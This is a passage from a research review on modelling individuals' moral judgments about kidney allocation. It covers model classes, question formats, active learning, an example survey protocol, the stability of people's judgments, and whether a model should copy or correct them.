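The usual hierarchical model lets people's weights differ but assumes that everyone combines the features by the same formula. Other people's answers cannot correct a mistake in that formula. If the formula is a linear score, a thousand more respondents will improve the estimate of the average slope for waiting time, but the model still cannot represent P18's threshold at five years.

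A mixture can also contain different kinds of rule, such as a linear score for one person and a points count for another. But a few random answers rarely show which rule someone uses. The invented person with the 5.5-year rule agreed with the best linear score on 55 of 60 pairs. If that person judged 20 pairs drawn at random from those 60, with repeats allowed, there would be an 18% chance that the two rules gave the same answer on all 20. Even if the rules differed on one or two, a single careless answer could point to the wrong rule. Choosing the questions better would help more than asking more random ones.

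McElfresh and colleagues tried several kinds of rule on real people. Their models differ mainly in what makes a person undecided, such as two patients who are nearly equal or two who are both strong candidates. They assumed that this indecision affects people's answers even when a survey forces a choice. Among the 132 people who had to choose, the neural network was the best of eight models at predicting new answers for 61, but it was not in the top three for another 61. For 57 people, the best model was one of two indecision models. The researchers conclude that no single model reflects everyone's choices.

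A count of winners is weak evidence for that, though it may well be true. With eight models and 20 test answers per person, different models would win for different people by chance, even if everyone used the same rule. A better test would be whether the model that wins on one half of a person's new answers also wins on the other half.

Their group-level results give little support for combining different rules in one model. They fitted a mixture of two submodels, each with its own weights and its own kind of indecision, to answers from 100 people. Among those forced to choose, the mixture gave new answers an average probability of 59%, and the best single indecision model did equally well. People may still follow different rules, because the mixture predicted the answers of a randomly chosen voter without identifying which submodel suited each person.

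### Tests that catch overfitting

The designer must choose the strength of both shrinkage and penalties on large weights, and a wrong choice can waste the person's answers. In the live version of their experiment, Wojtowicz and colleagues pulled each participant's weights toward the participant's own corrections with a strength of 2.0. In later analysis, lower strengths, between 0.01 and 1.0, worked better.

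If the designer set this strength using the same answers that test the model, the test score would be too high. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoided this by splitting the participants into five groups. They chose the settings using four groups and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They predicted each of a person's choices from that person's other choices, which makes good use of a set of only 20.

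For a hierarchical model, the test should also match the intended use. If the model will serve new users who have answered 20 questions, researchers should estimate the group distribution from other people, give the model 20 answers from each test person, and score it on that person's remaining answers. They should report results for people far from the average as well. If they publish only the mean, a method that helps 93% of people and harms 7% will look like an improvement for everyone.

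### From one moral question to another

People would need to answer fewer questions if a model of their kidney judgments could help to predict their judgments about driverless cars or food aid. In principle, a hierarchical model can do this by treating a person's weights in two domains as related. How much it would save depends on the correlation r between them. If researchers already know someone's weight in the first domain exactly, that knowledge is worth

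k × r² / (1 − r²)

answers in the second. With k = 25, a correlation of 0.5 is worth about 8 answers, and a correlation of 0.8 about 44. A moderate link between domains would therefore save very little questioning, and only a strong one would make a long survey unnecessary.

None of the studies above measured this correlation. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran separate experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, and did not test whether dimensions found in one domain work in another. They recommend a small pilot study for each new domain because the best settings differed between the two. Boerstler and colleagues warn that even basic results, such as how stable people's answers are, might be very different for moral choices outside kidney allocation.

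Abstract features might allow a model of a person's judgments to carry over from one domain to another. Kim and colleagues describe car passengers and pedestrians by general properties such as age and occupation, some of which also apply to patients. But the same property can matter for different reasons. Someone may favour a younger patient because the kidney will give them more years of life, and still think that a car should ignore age. Other properties, such as years on a waiting list, have no counterpart in a car crash. To find out what carries over, researchers would have to question the same people in both domains and collect enough answers to estimate each person's weights separately for each domain.

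## What should people be asked, and how?

Suppose two people would both give the kidney to patient A, who would gain 10 years of life, rather than to patient B, who would gain 20. One person adds up weighted features, and the other counts the features on which each patient is ahead, which favours A by three to two. A forced choice cannot reveal this difference, but other questions about the same two patients sometimes can.

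The table shows how one person might answer each kind of question. The matching answer follows from the invented weights in the first section, which put A ahead by 0.3 points.

| Form of question | Possible answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "A" | Only the direction |
| Choice with a coin-flip option | "Flip a coin" | Whether the person is willing to decide |
| Rating | "A 60, B 55" | How strong the preference is, and whether both patients are good candidates |
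| Matching | "They'd be equal if B gained 23 years" | An exchange rate between features |
| Stated reason | "A has waited longer" | Which features the person had in mind |
| Interview | "I assumed the dependent was a child" | Thresholds, assumptions and changes of mind |
| Response time | 20 seconds | A hint that the choice was hard |

### Letting people decline

In a pilot study for *Indecision Modeling*, 60 people had to choose between two patients in each of 15 pairs, while another 62 could also flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

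People apparently flip a coin in some cases where they do have a preference. If they flipped only when they had none, forcing them to choose should split those answers evenly between the two patients. In the forced group, 16.6% of answers went to the less popular patient in each pair. In the group that could flip a coin, that share is 22.7% if each patient gets half of every coin flip, and 11.3% if the coin flips are left out. The researchers rejected both ways of counting. If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that about 71% of the coin flips would have become choices of the more popular patient.

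Many people who decline to choose therefore do lean one way, but a forced choice can make the lean look like a conviction. The researchers describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. A model fitted to the forced answers would give one extra drink a week a large weight, although most of these people seem to think it shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

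A coin flip can also mean that the patients seem equal, that each is ahead on something important, or that the person does not want to play God. *Indecision Modeling* turns some of these reasons into formulas. Each of the three responses (A, B and the coin) gets a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to three options, turns the scores into probabilities. In the difference model, A's score is A's lead over B, B's score is the negative of that, and the coin has a fixed score. In the conflict model, a patient's score depends only on the feature where that patient compares worst with the other.

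If the coin's score is 0.5, the difference model predicts a coin flip 44% of the time for patients A and B, and the conflict model predicts one 64% of the time. Another pair of patients might differ only in that one has waited a year longer, which gives the same lead of 0.3. For that pair, the difference model still predicts 44%, but the conflict model predicts 49%, because no feature favours the other patient. Comparing how often someone flips a coin on both kinds of pair would give evidence of why they hesitate.

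In the main survey, 106 participants used the coin option at least once. Of the eight models tested, the difference model was best at predicting new answers for 29 of them, and a model of hesitation between two strong candidates was best for 22. Some of these wins are probably due to chance, but the conflict model was best for none of the 106, which counts against this version of it.

More specific options would directly separate the reasons for choosing the coin flip. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tried this with language models, replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". A survey of people could do the same, then ask which patient they would pick if they had to. The second question takes one more click, and the two answers together would show why someone is reluctant to choose and which patient they lean towards.

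### Ratings and matching

Ratings can be collected for one patient at a time or for two side by side. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) compared both arrangements with forced choice in ten studies of medical aid projects, with 9,187 participants. The arrangement matters because someone who sees only one patient has nothing to compare 10 years of life with. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. This is less of a problem for a model of one individual, which never has to compare scales between people.

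In matching, the person fills in a missing value that would make the two patients equal. With the invented weights, A leads by 0.3 and each year of life counts 0.10, so B would need three more years, or 23 in all. The second invented person, who counts each year at 0.20, would answer 16.5. If people could answer exactly, four well-chosen matches would be enough to work out all the exchange rates in a linear score with five features.

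The person who counts features can't give a number, because A leads by three features to two if B would gain more than 10 years, and by more if B would gain fewer. One matching question therefore distinguishes the two people from the start of this section. Keswani and colleagues suggest matching for future studies because it could show more clearly where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

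However, people don't treat matching and choosing as the same task. In an online experiment with 435 participants in the United States, they first filled in how many patients one medical project would have to treat to be as attractive as another that treated 100. Then they chose between the two projects they had just made equal. They were told to choose at random if they found the projects equally attractive, and were given a random number generator to do so.

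Almost all participants (95%) matched 100 women with 100 men, yet 82% of them then chose the project for women. Of the 81% who matched American and German patients equally, 90% chose the Americans. Others valued children more than adults and matched a smaller number of children with a larger number of adults, and 83% of them then chose the project with fewer children. Participants split almost evenly between two identical projects, so a habit of picking one position doesn't explain the results. Swedish participants who made their choices at least a month after matching showed the same three patterns.

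Psychologists call this the prominence effect: the attribute that is easier to justify gets more weight when people choose than when they match. Another possible explanation is that the number 100 on the screen pulled people's matches toward it. If it did, the matches understate how much people care about age. But if people choose whatever is easiest to defend, the forced choices may give gender or nationality a weight that people would reject as a policy.

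A kidney study could check for this by asking the person who answered 23 years to choose, on another day, between A and a B who would gain 23 years, and between the patients in other pairs they had matched. A model built from the matches predicts that they will pick the patient who would gain more life half the time. If they nearly always pick that patient, years of life weigh more in their choices than in their matches, and the designer has to decide whether the model should follow the choices or the matches.

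### Asking for reasons

The simplest way to learn which features someone considered is to ask them after each choice. In *Choice-justifications after allocating resources in helping dilemmas*, Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2017) had Swedish students choose between charity projects and then say how important different types of reasons had been. Free-text answers can include reasons that the researchers did not think of, but someone then has to interpret the answers.

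*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) combined people's choices with their free-text reasons to estimate how each person ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination. It used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices.

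Their choices-only method starts from a table of which values are relevant to which policies. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the policies it is relevant to. If someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, nature and landscape scores 70, because it is relevant to every policy except the third. But the table lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six, so it scores 100 and comes first whatever people choose.

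People's reasons help correct this. If someone names one value to explain the points they gave a policy, the method can stop treating the higher-ranked values they didn't mention as relevant to that policy. This change applies only to that person, whose ranking is then recalculated. Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method.

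This result supports asking people for their reasons, and reasons alone did almost as well as reasons and choices together. But the test favoured this approach, because the evaluators read the same explanations that the method relied on, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The evaluators also agreed with each other on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged.

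If someone choosing who gets a kidney picked A and mentioned only the waiting list, the method would count dependents as having played no part. That may be wrong, because people leave out some of their reasons. It would be safer to treat the stated reason as a first guess and test it with another pair, in which A has waited longer but has no dependents.

Liscio and colleagues also tried to save effort by first consulting the participants whose choices and reasons conflicted most. In a simulation using the existing answers, this worked no better than picking participants at random. The rule tended to select people who had written very little, because a short explanation produces a ranking with most values tied, which differs greatly from the ranking based on choices.

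### How well do people know their own rules?

Interviews can reveal assumptions that would not show up in survey answers or in a model fitted to a person's choices. Participant P14 chose to give a kidney to a patient who stood to gain 10 years of life and had one dependent, imagining that the dependent was a child who would be a young adult by the time the patient died. P13 said that working hours shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life.

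Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave while comparing patients than from their general descriptions of their strategy. One participant, P7, said the transplant's chance of success mattered more than dependents, but didn't say how much more. Asking people to imagine designing rules for a hospital may also have encouraged them to describe a policy instead of their own method.

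Evidence from outside ethics is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People also reported their own choice processes more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring them from what they had picked.

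People knew less about how they had combined the features than about how much weight they had given each one. The standardized coefficients linking the shortcuts people reported to those their choices suggested were 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. This suggests asking people directly which features matter and roughly how much, but using their choices to find out whether they add up the weights, count the features or stop at the first difference.

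Timing may partly explain the contrast with the kidney interviews. Morris and colleagues asked for weights after 100 choices, and the kidney interviewers asked after three. People may also be less candid about moral choices. Few people are embarrassed to say they prefer a house with a good kitchen, but someone who favours patients without a criminal record might not want to tell an interviewer.

Response times don't depend on what people are willing to say, and a survey can record them at no extra cost. But a slow answer about patients A and B might mean that the person found the choice close, was reading carefully or was interrupted. In the tests by Cousins and colleagues, a model that used response times was no more accurate than the best models without them. Hiding each fact until the person clicks on it might reveal more. Someone who compares patients feature by feature should move back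 and forth between them, while someone who scores each patient separately should read all about one and then the other. But having to click could change how people decide.

### Could a language model run the interview?

Keswani and colleagues propose adding short interviews to surveys because full interviews are expensive. For their own interviews, they paid participants at least $20 each and also needed a human interviewer. A language model could cheaply ask follow-up questions, such as whether it matters that A's dependent is elderly. In a more limited exchange, participants in the 2026 study by Wojtowicz and colleagues confirmed or corrected a model's guesses.

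An interviewer is more likely to influence people's answers in an open conversation. If the interviewer suggests that A's longer wait is a matter of fairness, a participant who hadn't thought of it may agree. A language model conducting the interview would probably suggest common reasons more often than rare ones, which would make the models of the participants more alike than the participants are. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign participants to a human interviewer, a language model or no interview, and then compare how well the resulting models predict the choices participants make a week later.

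### Choosing the next question

Once a model has a rough idea of someone's weights, most random pairs of patients teach it little. Active learning means choosing each next question by how much its answer should teach the model. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Show the person a pair of patients and record the answer.
2. Refit the model to all the answers so far.
3. Generate many possible pairs and calculate how informative each would be.
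4. Ask about the most informative pair, then go back to step 2.

In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate pairs at each step and tested two rules for picking one. The closest-scores rule picks the pair whose two patients have the most similar scores under the current model. The Bayesian rule works with the whole range of weights that could explain the answers so far, and looks for a pair on which those possible versions of the person disagree. It picks the pair with the highest value of

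information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction)

where H measures uncertainty. Measured in bits, H is 1 for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one.

Suppose the only versions left are the two invented people from the first section, who differ in how much they value a year of life. One gives A a 57% chance of being chosen over B and the other gives 33%, so the answer is worth about 0.04 bits of information. If instead A would gain 5 years, has three dependents and has waited 7 years, while B would gain 25 years, has no dependents and has waited 3, with everything else equal, the chances become 73% and 27%. The answer is then worth 0.16 bits, nearly four times as much. The closest-scores rule, taken literally, could choose a pair of identical patients, for which the answer would be worth nothing because both versions predict 50%.

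The researchers compared both rules with random questions, using 50 simulated people for each condition. These people answered up to 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features. A linear model fitted to their answers then predicted 1,000 new comparisons.

| Simulated person | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Consistent, with a linear rule | Both rules better in every case |
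| Makes random errors when answering | Bayesian rule better even with large errors, closest-scores rule only with small ones |
| Weights vary from one question to the next | No gain at almost any level of variation |
| Switches to entirely new weights, 5 features | Bayesian rule ahead again within 20 questions, on average |
| Switches to entirely new weights, 10 features | Both rules similar or worse |
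| Uses a small decision tree | Bayesian rule slightly better with many features; both similar or worse with few |
| Uses interactions between features | Better only when there are far fewer interactions than features |

How well active learning worked also depended on when preferences changed and by how much. Some simulated people started out using 10 features, then switched to using only the most important one. When this happened after 20 or 30 questions, active learning did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. It recovered well from smaller changes, such as a switch from all the features to the four most important. After a large change, active learning still chooses questions based on early answers that no longer describe the person.

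A wrong model class causes a similar problem. The rule selects questions that would help estimate the weights of a linear score precisely, which may not be the questions that would reveal a threshold. If a linear model treats P17's changing weight on waiting time as random variation, active learning will probably bring little gain, as it did for the simulated people whose weights varied.

The simulations give reasonable support for active learning when the list of features is short and the person's views are fairly settled, but no real person answered these questions. Active learning might work less well with real people, because the pairs a model is unsure about are often the ones people find hard, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people are less consistent on difficult pairs. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers, and using the Bayesian rule with a wider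 class of models that includes both linear scores and trees. A designer should also choose some questions at random, because accuracy on pairs picked for their difficulty is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

### An example protocol for one person

The protocol below is only an illustration. It uses two sessions a week apart and allows 12 seconds per comparison, somewhat more than the 8.5 seconds that people in the larger Duke survey took on repeated pairs.

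| Step | What the person does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: screening | Sorts ten facts about patients into "should count", "should not count" and "unsure" | 5 |
| Day 1: interview | Compares three pairs aloud, answers two matching questions and explains any thresholds | 15 |
| Day 1: comparisons | Judges 20 random pairs, then 40 chosen by the Bayesian rule, with an option to decline | 12 |
| Day 8: comparisons | Judges 20 pairs from day 1 again, mixed with 40 new random pairs | 12 |
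| Day 8: review | Checks the fitted model and some cases it got wrong | 15 |
| Total | | 59 |

The participant would receive about $26 at the rate paid for the kidney interviews, which was $20 for 45 minutes. An interviewer who spends half an hour preparing and half an hour with the participant would add $40, assuming $40 an hour, bringing the total to $66. A survey of 600 comparisons would need no interviewer and would pay the participant about $38, but it would take 26 minutes longer and, in the Duke design, require ten sessions.

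If the participant says at screening that only years of life, dependents and waiting time should count, a linear score has three weights, and the 60 comparisons on day 1 are about as many as Dawes's guideline requires. The designer should still vary the excluded features in a few of the random pairs, in case the participant's choices depend on them.

In the interview, the participant says that waiting time matters only from the fifth year. The designer adds a version of the model with that threshold and uses the Bayesian rule to find pairs for which its predictions differ from those of the plain linear score. One such pair is a patient who has waited 4 years and one who has waited 1 year but would gain five more years of life. With the invented weights, the first patient has a 60% chance of being chosen under the linear score and 38% under the threshold version.

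The 40 new pairs on day 8 aren't used to fit the model, so they provide a fair but rough test. If the model gets 32 right, its true accuracy could be from about 64% to 91%. The 20 repeated pairs show how often the participant agrees with their own earlier answers, which gives a baseline for judging the model's errors.

For the review, the designer translates the model into plain statements, such as "one dependent counts as much as six years of life", and shows the participant several pairs that the model predicted wrongly. People may approve anything that sounds sensible, so the designer first shows two unlabelled models, the participant's own and a stranger's, and asks which is theirs. If the participant then wants to change a rule, the designer saves the corrected model alongside the original and tests both on a few new pairs.

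## What should the model learn when a person's judgments change?

Anyone who judges 20 pairs of patients again after a week, as in the protocol above, will probably answer some of them differently. One of the two answers may be a slip, the person may find the patients about equal, or they may have changed their mind. The model should treat these cases differently. Surveys that ask each question only once have the same problem, but the designer can't see it.

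### The same six pairs, ten times over

The two surveys by Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same six pairs of patients in each of the ten sessions. Each pair appeared once per session in the smaller survey and twice in the larger one. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats hard to recognise.

In the smaller survey, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, and 95.3%, 93.9% and 89.7% of the time on the three that were meant to be hard. Answers were least stable for the pair that set a patient who had two drinks a day against a non-drinker with one child and two serious crimes on record. People wavered more in the larger survey, where they gave their usual answer on the disputed pairs about 87% of the time on average. They also took longer to give answers that went against their usual choice.

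| Disputed pair (years of life gained by A and B) | People who never wavered | Mean seconds for usual answer | Mean seconds for the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or 20 years | 20 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 10 or 20 years | 15 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 5 or 10 years | 23 | 9.1 | 12.4 |

Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. (The published counts behind the second column add up to 55 people, so they may be slightly too high.)

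Haste does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers kept only answers that took nine seconds or more, stability across all six pairs was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and people were still 99.0% stable on it.

The best explanation the researchers found was that people waver when a choice is close. They fitted a linear score to each person's answers and measured the gap between the two patients' scores. On the disputed pairs, a larger gap went with higher stability, with a correlation of 0.43. That accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation in stability, so closeness, at least as a linear score measures it, is only part of the explanation.

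The way the scores were fitted may explain some of that correlation. The researchers used all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, and giving different answers to the same pair brings the two patients' fitted scores closer together. In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this by fitting the scores only to pairs that weren't repeated, and still found that people were less stable when the scores were close. The patients in this study had eight features, and people changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. As in the earlier surveys, many people dropped out. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed three or more sessions.

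### Do the fitted models change too?

The repeated pairs test only six cases, but the random forests that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to single sessions also use the other answers. In the larger survey, forests from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs. Forests from different people agreed on 73.4%, and those forests were trained on far more answers.

The figure was 88.6% for a simulated person with one fixed rule. This person always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, and breaks ties by considering elderly dependents, years of life, obesity and working hours, in that order. The figure for real people was nine points lower, which Boerstler and colleagues took as evidence that people change their decision-making model from session to session.

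The shortfall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated person never makes an error or wavers. Someone with fixed weights who wavers on close pairs would also give each session's forest slightly different answers to learn from. A fairer baseline would simulate people with fixed weights who waver as often as the real ones do.

A better test is to compare sessions separated by different lengths of time, since random wavering should be just as common between sessions one day apart as ten days apart. In the follow-up, agreement between the models of two sessions fell as the time between them grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Judgments seem to drift slightly over two weeks.

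Keswani and colleagues also sorted their participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. The 147 people above the median on both relied increasingly on their most important features as the sessions went on. The 153 below the median on both used many features and kept changing how much each one counted. Neural networks fitted to individual people had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the second group. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict an answer that a person chooses effectively at random. But for three of the four sessions used for fitting, the second group's errors also increased as more questions passed, which suggests that their models were going out of date.

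### Other moral questions, a week apart

People waver on other moral questions too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone in each of six stories should cause one death to save five others. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Ratings from the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, switching between yes and no. Still, 46% of people never crossed it on any story. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in people's answers to two general questionnaires about morality, so these dilemmas are not unusually unstable.

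Few of the reversals look like considered changes of mind. When 241 of the participants returned for a third week, those who had already reversed their judgment of a story were more likely to reverse it again. About 16% of people said they had changed their mind about a story after thinking about or discussing it, and they made only about 19% of the reversals. This figure is rough because people can be wrong about why their answers changed.

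Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, drew a more reassuring conclusion from similar data. Their 122 participants judged the same dilemmas in two sessions, and according to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, people's average answers in the two sessions also correlated at 0.66. In two further studies, people made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to affect how readily they accept sacrificing one person for several. Those who accepted it more readily than others tended to do so across contexts, and the aggregated judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

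The two conclusions are compatible, because averaging cancels out much of the wavering. If two single judgments have a correlation of only 0.2, the averages of two sets of 16 judgments have a correlation of 16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.8. Estimating a model's weights also combines many answers, so the model can capture someone's general leanings and still fail to predict their answer tomorrow about one close pair.

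### Four reasons for a different answer

Response stability ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses A five times and then B five times scores 50%, the same as someone who gives five As and five Bs in any other order. But only 2 of the 252 possible orders contain a single switch, so seeing one is good evidence that something changed. Such patterns can help a designer separate four causes.

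**Random error.** People misread numbers and lose concentration, presumably on easy pairs as well as hard ones. In the larger Duke survey, about 0.7% of answers to the easy pairs went against the person's usual choice. If people guess when they lose concentration, half of their guesses will match their usual choice anyway, so they must be guessing about 1.4% of the time. A model can include this rate as ε (epsilon):

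P(A over B) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × Bradley–Terry chance

The extra term limits how much a slip changes the weights. Suppose someone picks a patient who is 6 points behind. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives that choice a 0.25% chance, so fitting the model to the choice pulls all the weights towards zero. With ε at 0.014, the chance is 0.9%, and the weights can stay closer to where they were. Guessing at this rate would explain less than one of the 13 points of instability on the disputed pairs. Guessing would probably be more common in other surveys, because Boerstler and colleagues had already removed sessions in which someone failed an attention check.

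**Near-ties** need no new term. The first invented person from the start of this report puts A ahead by 0.3 points and so chooses A 57% of the time. The model predicts a response stability of about 61% over 20 presentations, so this wavering is no reason to change the weights. The designer should keep the 57% instead of rounding it up to "A", and could offer a coin flip as a third answer.

**Missing information.** P14, one of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, imagined a patient's dependent as a child. Suppose a survey mentions "one dependent" without giving an age, and the invented person counts a child as 2.3 points and a grown-up dependent as nothing. If they picture a child, A leads by 2.0 and they choose A 88% of the time. If they picture a grown-up, B leads by 0.3 and they choose A only 43% of the time. The model then needs a hidden fact, with q as the chance that the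 person pictures a child:

P(A over B) = q × 0.88 + (1 − q) × 0.43

When q is one half, this gives 65%, which looks just like a mild preference for A. Asking about the same pair again won't distinguish the two explanations, but stating the dependent's age will. If the answers then become much more stable, missing information was a large part of the cause.

When a person really changes their mind, the model's weights need to vary over time. One method lets each weight move a little between sessions and estimates from the answers how far it tends to move. A simpler method counts older answers less. Either method wastes data if the person hasn't changed. For example, if each session counts half as much as the next, 600 answers spread evenly over ten sessions provide only about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones. But ignoring a real change can produce a wrong estimate. If someone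 gives dependents no weight for five sessions and a weight of 1.2 for the next five, a model that fits one weight to all ten sessions will estimate roughly 0.6, which doesn't match the person's view in either period.

A person's answers can also change while their rule stays the same. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, studied how people would share out a scarce cure during an imaginary epidemic. In their model, each group contributes w × min(x, c) to the value of a policy, where w is the group's weight, x is the share of the group that has received the cure, and c is the share beyond which giving the group more adds no value. Suppose someone gives elderly people a weight of 3 until half of them have the cure, and people who followed public health rules a weight of 2 until 80% have it. This person would give the cure to the elderly first, then switch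 to the rule-followers once half the elderly had it. If a model didn't include earlier allocations, the switch would look like noise or a change of mind. The 33 participants' choices seemed to depend on earlier allocations, though the sample was too small for statistical significance. This could also happen in a kidney survey if someone who has just turned down three parents feels that the next kidney should go to a parent.

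The larger Duke survey showed each repeated pair twice in a session, so its data can also be used to compare how often people contradict themselves within a session and between sessions. People are unlikely to reconsider their values within a session. If the two rates are the same, slips and near-ties are probably enough to explain the contradictions. If the rate is higher between sessions, moods, outside events or real changes of mind are adding to them.

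### Copy the answers or correct them?

A designer who knows why someone's answers changed still has to decide what the model should be built to do. Suppose a surgeon chooses patient A in 12 of 20 presentations of the same pair. A model that always chooses A will match 60% of the surgeon's answers. One that chooses A at random 60% of the time reproduces the surgeon's inconsistency but matches only 52% of the answers on average (0.6² + 0.4²). It also chooses between patients by chance, which is hard to justify unless the surgeon would have accepted a coin flip.

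The strongest reason for copying actual judgments is that researchers can check whether the model's predictions match the person's answers. Copying also keeps the designer's opinions out of the model, since nobody has to decide which of the surgeon's answers were mistakes. Some apparent inconsistency may also be part of how a person decides, as with the changing weight P17 gave to waiting time.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give a reason for a model to do more than copy a person's judgments. People don't mind if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but they do object when someone calls an act wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday for no reason. Incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, so a model that copies both copies at least one mistake. The argument is weaker for forced choices, because someone who picks A today and B tomorrow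 may think on both days that either choice is acceptable, in which case the two answers don't conflict.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, argue for correcting distortions in a person's judgments. They describe a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. who had a few minutes to choose which patient would get a kidney and no time to read the charts. A model that copied this decision would copy the effects of tiredness and missing information. They want the model to predict what the surgeon would decide without ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. Most people already accept that these factors distort moral judgment and criticise others for them, so the correction applies the surgeon's own standards.

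Some corrections are simple, such as removing a person's tendency to favour whichever patient appears on the left. The designer can add a term b to the difference in score when A is on the left and subtract it when A is on the right. If A's true lead is 0.3 and b is 0.4, the person chooses A 67% of the time on the left and 48% on the right. Once the model has learned b from many pairs, the designer sets it to zero for predictions, and the predicted chance of choosing A becomes 57% on either side. Few people would object, because hardly anyone thinks a patient's position on a screen should matter.

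Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose measuring the effects of ignorance by giving people different amounts of information and seeing how their judgments change. To measure the effects of confusion, they suggest varying how many features the patients differ on, for example three, six or nine. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the other features may have confused them. Researchers must measure such effects by comparing judgments made by the same person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments which show each wording to a different group cannot accurately estimate how much wording affects judgment.

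Defenders of copying can reply that the designer now decides what counts as an error. "Excessive" emotion is a matter of opinion, and someone who gives weight to a feature only alongside eight others may have a sensible view about context. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that confusion and context-dependence may be hard to tell apart. In the follow-up survey, for example, people who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide. They may instead have been working out what they cared about, and then the later answers would be better. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell which from people's choices alone.

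A corrected judgment is also harder to check, because the person has never given it. A designer could test it by recording the corrected prediction, then asking the person again when they are rested, fully informed and unhurried. If the correction predicts that answer better than a plain copy does, the designer has good reason to use it. This test would work well for tiredness, missing facts and screen position, but less well for strong emotions, which the person may still feel the next day and may think are justified.

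### When there may be no settled view

Both approaches assume that the person already has a view, but some people may form one only when asked. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found in six studies with 719 participants that the way researchers ask about two acts can reverse which one people judge to be more moral. People's different answers to matching and choosing also suggest that they form some views in response to the question. If two equally good methods give opposite answers, a designer who picks one helps decide what the person's view will be.

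False feedback can also shift kidney judgments. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and colleagues randomly assigned people to be told that they cared more about life expectancy or that they cared more about dependents. People then chose between pairs of patients in which one had more years to live and the other had more dependents. The table shows how often they chose the patient with more years to live in the two experiments that gave the feedback before any kidney choices. It leaves out two groups who first had to say whether they agreed with the feedback.

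| Feedback | Second experiment (322 people) | Third experiment (369 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| "AI": you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| "AI": you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

Only the feedback about life expectancy that supposedly came from psychologists had a clear effect. The same feedback from an AI fell just short of statistical significance in the second experiment and well short in the third, and feedback about dependents had no detectable effect from either source. These results show that some judgments can move a long way after a single sentence, though not that people will believe anything about their own values. The review step in the protocol above could also shift people's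 judgments, because telling someone what their model has learned about them is the same kind of feedback.

In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices before receiving the AI's feedback, and the feedback had no effect on their next ten. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants had already formed explicit rules, which was easy because one patient in every pair had 20 years to live and no dependents. If so, answering questions may have made their views firmer.

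There is good evidence against the strongest version of this objection. People rarely wavered on the easy kidney pairs, and the feedback did not make them stop considering dependents or life expectancy altogether. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes people see as moral tend to survive a direct challenge. The objection is most convincing for close pairs and for features that people have never had to weigh against each other, which are also the cases where a model would be most useful.

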